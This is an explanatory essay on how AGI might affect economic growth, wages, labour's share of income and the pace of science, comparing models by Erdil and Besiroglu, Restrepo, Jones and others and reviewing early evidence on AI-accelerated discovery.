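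People often treat three claims about AGI as one: that it will come soon, that it will come suddenly, and that it will change a great deal. Suppose AGI eventually makes world output ten times as large as it would otherwise be. If that takes five years, AGI adds about 58 per cent a year to growth. If it takes thirty years, it adds about 8 per cent a year, and if it takes a century, about 2.3 per cent. Life during the change would be very different in each case, but AGI would eventually multiply output by ten in all of them. A late arrival or slow adoption is therefore not enough reason to expect AGI to change little.

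### Workers that a company can copy

A company that needs another engineer today has to find someone who has spent at least twenty years growing up and learning. With AGI, it could train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allowed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the company could choose to copy only its best model, whereas people's abilities vary. The copies could work at any hour, and an improvement to the model would reach all of them at once. The supply of labour would grow with the stock of chips instead of the population.

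How many workers a stock of chips could replace depends on several assumptions:

- The stock has the computing power of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. Broadcom alone shipped a fifth of that in the third quarter of 2026.
- Each H100 can perform 4 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice.
- All the chips run AI workers, and none train new models.
- An AI worker needs as many operations a second as a human brain and gets as much done in an hour as an average person.
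- A person works 2,000 hours a year and an AI worker all 8,760.
- Each chip costs $30,000, lasts three years and uses $30,000 of electricity in that time, which is a cautiously high figure.

The chips then perform 1.6 × 10²² operations a second. Dividing this by the number needed to match a human brain gives the number of AI workers running at any moment, and multiplying by 4.38 accounts for their working longer hours than people.

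| Operations a second per AI worker | Running at any moment | Equivalent full-time people | Cost per full-time equivalent, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 16 million | 70 million | $2,900 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.6 million | 7 million | $29,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 160,000 | 700,000 | $290,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 16,000 | 70,000 | $2.9 million |

Erdil and Besiroglu use 10¹⁵ as their best guess for the brain, while Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The chips could do the work of more than two-fifths of the American labour force if the lowest figure is right, but if the highest is right they could not staff one large company, and hardly anyone would pay to use them. The brain also shows only what is physically possible, and the first AGI would probably need more computation than a brain does.

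But even a thousandfold shortage of chips need not last long. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5 times a year, as chip sales have, it would grow a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. At 50 per cent a year, that would take 17 years. Better methods would shorten the wait by letting each chip run more AI workers. So even if a laboratory invented AGI suddenly, its effect on the economy would grow gradually as companies built enough chips to run it.

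### Growth that feeds itself

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30 per cent above its highest earlier level. Their main argument is that rising output today buys more machines but not more people. If AI could do people's work, output could buy more of both. In their model, output Y depends on ideas A and on everything that investment can add to, K, which now includes AI workers:

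Y = A × K^β

Ideas improve at a rate proportional to I^λ / A^φ, where I is the investment in research and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. An estimate for the American economy puts λ/φ at about 0.32, so β only has to be above 0.68. If β is 0.9, for example, doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 1.87 directly and eventually by another 1.25 through better ideas, or 2.3 in total, so each round of investment can fund a proportionally larger one.

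They also find that growth could be explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. The condition in their model is

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Their estimate of the cost was about $15,000, higher than the first row of the table mainly because it does not count the longer hours. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough, which is normal for a rich country. If an AI worker needs ten times the computation, people would have to invest everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely until hardware became cheaper. At the rate they assume, with prices halving every two and a half years, a tenfold fall takes about eight years.

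Land and energy would eventually stop such growth, but perhaps not early on. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 per cent of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use. Factories may be a tighter limit, since even China's economy sustained only about 10 per cent growth a year during its boom. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century was about even, and warned against confidence because the models extrapolate far beyond anything economists have observed.

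Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a more complete model of the same process. It combines compute growth, the automation of work and investment decisions, including the cost of expanding quickly. Users can change the assumptions, which makes it better suited to comparing scenarios than to picking one growth rate.

Restrepo finds fast but steady growth instead. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. Once there is enough compute to do all the work that growth depends on, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does science, new ideas add to that growth. In that case, with compute growing 10 per cent a year and the value of 0.32 used above, output would grow about 13 per cent a year.

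Restrepo concludes that AGI need not cause explosive growth, but this depends on his assumption that compute grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. If companies spent a constant share of rising output on chips, compute would grow faster as output grew, and his equations would also produce accelerating growth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly people can build chip factories and power plants.

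### Why the last tasks matter most

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that "weak links" will hold growth back. He reasons that a business must complete many different tasks to succeed, so perfecting most of them achieves little while the rest stay slow. His example is the Challenger space shuttle, which was destroyed by brittle rubber seals even though everything else worked.

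Economists describe weak links with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper than another, firms use only about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other. With two equally important tasks, completed in amounts x₁ and x₂, output is

1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

Output is 1 when both amounts are 1. If AI makes the first task, which is half the work, infinitely productive, 0.5/x₁ falls to zero and output only doubles, to 1/0.5, or 2. If AI instead makes 90 per cent of tasks infinitely productive, the same formula gives 1/0.1, a tenfold rise.

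These results assume that the people whose tasks AI takes over do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise much more.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

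The truth is probably in between, since some accountants could become good nurses but many could not. The largest figures also assume unlimited AI labour, and the earlier example shows that this would take an enormous number of chips.

In this model, steady automation makes growth accelerate. Suppose AI takes over one more percentage point of tasks each year and nobody changes jobs. Output grows by 1 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the fifty-first and 11 per cent in the ninety-first. In the ninety-seventh year it grows by a third, because so few slow tasks remain. An economy could therefore grow at ordinary rates for decades and then explosively, without any sudden advance in AI.

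The results are extremely sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an estimate in which AI could do the 34 per cent of tasks that people can do remotely. Multiplying the remote workforce by 1,000 multiplies output by 300 if the elasticity is 10, but only by 1.5 to 3 if it is 0.5. An elasticity of 10 is hard to believe for the whole economy, because a thousand more architects cannot replace the builders of a house.

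### Could even AGI have modest effects?

Sceptics can point out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and that electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers did not permanently raise that rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's journal article, gives computers as the clearest cautionary example. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because computing became so cheap that it stopped limiting most work.

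The work that AGI cannot do could limit its effect on the economy. If AGI did all office work, people would still have to build houses, care for patients and repair power lines. AGI could not create land, and organisations and governments would take time to change. Jones calculates that unlimited free software would raise American output by only about 2 per cent, which is software's share of the economy. In another of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 per cent. That is about nine years of normal growth, and spread over two decades it would add less than one percentage point a year.

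The 19 per cent figure assumes very weak links, however. In the formula above, automating half the work produces so small a gain only if the elasticity of substitution is about 0.2, even if nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Those estimates may be too high for this purpose, because part of the substitution they measure comes from firms automating new tasks. Nobody has measured the elasticity when AI does half of all work.

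In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to base the argument on data. They find that automation helps mainly because machines improve faster than people, so progress on a task speeds up once machines take it over. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in American total factor productivity by 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the other tasks would have limited output.

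In their projections, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so some limit outside the model would stop the acceleration before then.

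Neither projection deserves much confidence. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. The results also changed considerably between drafts. Their January 2026 draft projected growth reaching at least 5 per cent within 75 years in every scenario, though output was only 4 per cent above trend by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. The two camps also disagree about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario.

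The sceptics' case is convincing for an AGI that works only on computers, at least for its first decade or two. It is much weaker for AGI that can also control capable robots. Earlier inventions left most tasks to people, so the steady 2 per cent growth is poor evidence about an economy in which machines could do nearly everything. But manufacturing the robots would take time, so this stage would probably be gradual even if the software were ready.

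### Wages and labour's share of income

In Restrepo's model, people's work still has value after AGI, and a worker can earn as much as it would cost to do the same work with compute. But the supply of compute keeps growing while the number of people does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Suppose the world's compute could do as much work as all its people. Labour would then receive half of all income. If compute grew 2.5 times a year and wages stayed the same, labour's share would fall to about 6 per cent in three years. Workers would be no poorer, but the owners of chips would receive nearly all the new income.

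Restrepo also shows that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to earn. This argument holds only if people and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers in such a zone would also need land, energy and machines, and the AI economy might outbid them. The result also applies only to total wages, so many individuals could still earn less.

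*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, is less reassuring. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in new capital. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough valuable work and wages can rise indefinitely. If AI eventually does every task, wages collapse. They can fall even before then if automation outpaces investment, because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. The pace of automation can therefore determine how wages change for a long time, but slowing it cannot prevent the collapse if machines eventually do everything more cheaply.

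Partial automation can raise pay. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones explains that they do much more than read scans, so help with that task makes the rest of their time more valuable. He expects the opposite for drivers, because a machine might take over their whole job.

### A century of science in a decade?

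AGI could be transformative by speeding up scientific progress, even if it did little for the existing economy. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term effects of AI, argue that AI systems doing research could produce a century's technological progress in a decade. According to Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

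Fitting a century of discovery into a decade would take far more than ten times as much research. If research effort normally grows by 4 per cent a year, or about 50-fold in a century, and doubling it doubles the pace of discovery, AI would have to raise effort tenfold at the start and then another 50-fold over the decade as ideas became harder to find, a 500-fold increase altogether. Chips could supply this if their stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year and AI could do every part of research.

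Experiments are the main obstacle to faster research. If a fifth of research time goes to steps nobody can shorten, research can speed up at most fivefold, and a century's progress would still take at least 20 years. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that in biomedicine, a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Governments could award grants faster, but nobody can speed up a study of how a treatment affects patients over ten years. Mathematics and software have few such delays, so they will probably speed up first.

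The early evidence partly fits this expectation. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Cunningham and Rush, looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries up to August 2026. The clearest change was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The widely used program cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June, about eight times the 2025 rate. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, had 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, about eleven times the 2025 rate. For Firefox, the rate rose less than threefold.

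These figures count disclosed flaws and overstate the change in actual security. In the first half of 2026, disclosures rose by 45 per cent from the previous six months, but the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers may not have caught up yet.

Mathematics had probably sped up too, though Cunningham and Rush found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but that doesn't measure their quality. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample. Cunningham and Rush's data end before the autumn, when AI produced hundreds more mathematical results.

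Researchers found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the chess program Stockfish. This is surprising, because a computer can check a faster algorithm as easily as it can check a security flaw. Easy checking alone therefore cannot explain where AI speeds up discovery. People may have spent much more on finding flaws, or the remaining improvements to algorithms may be harder for current models. AI companies may also keep their best training methods secret, and METR's later findings at Anthropic make that explanation more plausible.

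MacAskill and Moorhouse are predicting what much better AI could do, so a year of data on current models cannot refute their prediction. But for science as a whole to move ten times faster, hundreds of fields would need gains like those of cURL and OpenSSL, and many of those fields depend on laboratories and patients. A large but uneven acceleration looks more likely than a uniform one.

### Effects that growth figures miss

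Some of the largest effects would barely appear in economic output. Conversable Economist suggests that the most valuable result of AI research might be several more decades of healthy life for the average person. GDP would record what people paid for the treatments, which could be a small part of what the extra years were worth to them.

Military power can also shift without showing up in GDP. An army that used AI to find flaws in its rivals' computers, plan operations and control large numbers of drones might gain a decisive advantage without spending much. A country could do this without a fast-growing economy if it devoted enough chips to military work. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the incentive to seek such an advantage to make a lasting international ban on AI difficult. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed but not stopped.

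Governments and companies could also depend less on people. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, and employers need staff, who can strike or leave. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but with AGI "we would not be missed". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil-rich governments that often neglect their citizens. Output could grow quickly while most people lost influence over how it was used.

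The comparison with oil has limits, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and shares the proceeds widely. Voters could tax the owners of compute or make compute partly public property, and Restrepo discusses both options. Their success would depend on how much power those owners already had.

Harm might also come before the economic gains. Automating most of the tasks in a process brings little benefit while one remains a bottleneck, but an attacker can stop the whole process by disrupting a single task. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI could therefore do severe damage while sceptics are still right that growth has not changed.

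Jones estimates how much preventing a catastrophe would be worth. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year would be justified, provided the spending removed the risk. Jones does not address whether it would, so his figure measures only the value of safety.

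### What gradual arrival changes

A slower arrival mainly gives people time. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that weak links could give humanity about 75 years to deal with inequality, politics and the dangers of AI. That estimate came from their January draft, and in the extreme case of the March draft, growth explodes around 2060. But even twenty years is long enough for many workers to retire instead of being dismissed, for students to choose other careers, and for governments to try new taxes. Developers could also fix faults in weaker systems before anyone depended on stronger ones.

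How useful a delay is depends on its cause. Restrepo distinguishes a shortage of compute from a shortage of methods. If companies know how to automate a job but lack the chips, they replace people gradually and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful but the method is missing, nothing happens for years, and then a discovery can let companies automate a whole task at once. Workers whose skills AI cannot yet copy may earn unusually high wages until it can. A country's average income could rise smoothly through hundreds of such shocks, so gradual growth would not guarantee gradual change for any particular worker.

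A gradual arrival would probably also make it harder for one company or country to gain complete control, since its rivals would have time to copy its methods and build their own chips. But harmful changes would have time to become normal. People might accept losing a little of their bargaining power every year for thirty years, even if they would resist losing most of it in a single year.

Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He thinks the ultimate effects could still be large if they take 30 years instead of 5. He is probably right about the technology itself, since the same AGI could eventually do the same work however long it took to arrive. It is less certain that the same people would own it. While employers still need people, workers can demand a share of the income from chips, and that is much easier when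 labour earns half of national income than when it earns 6 per cent.
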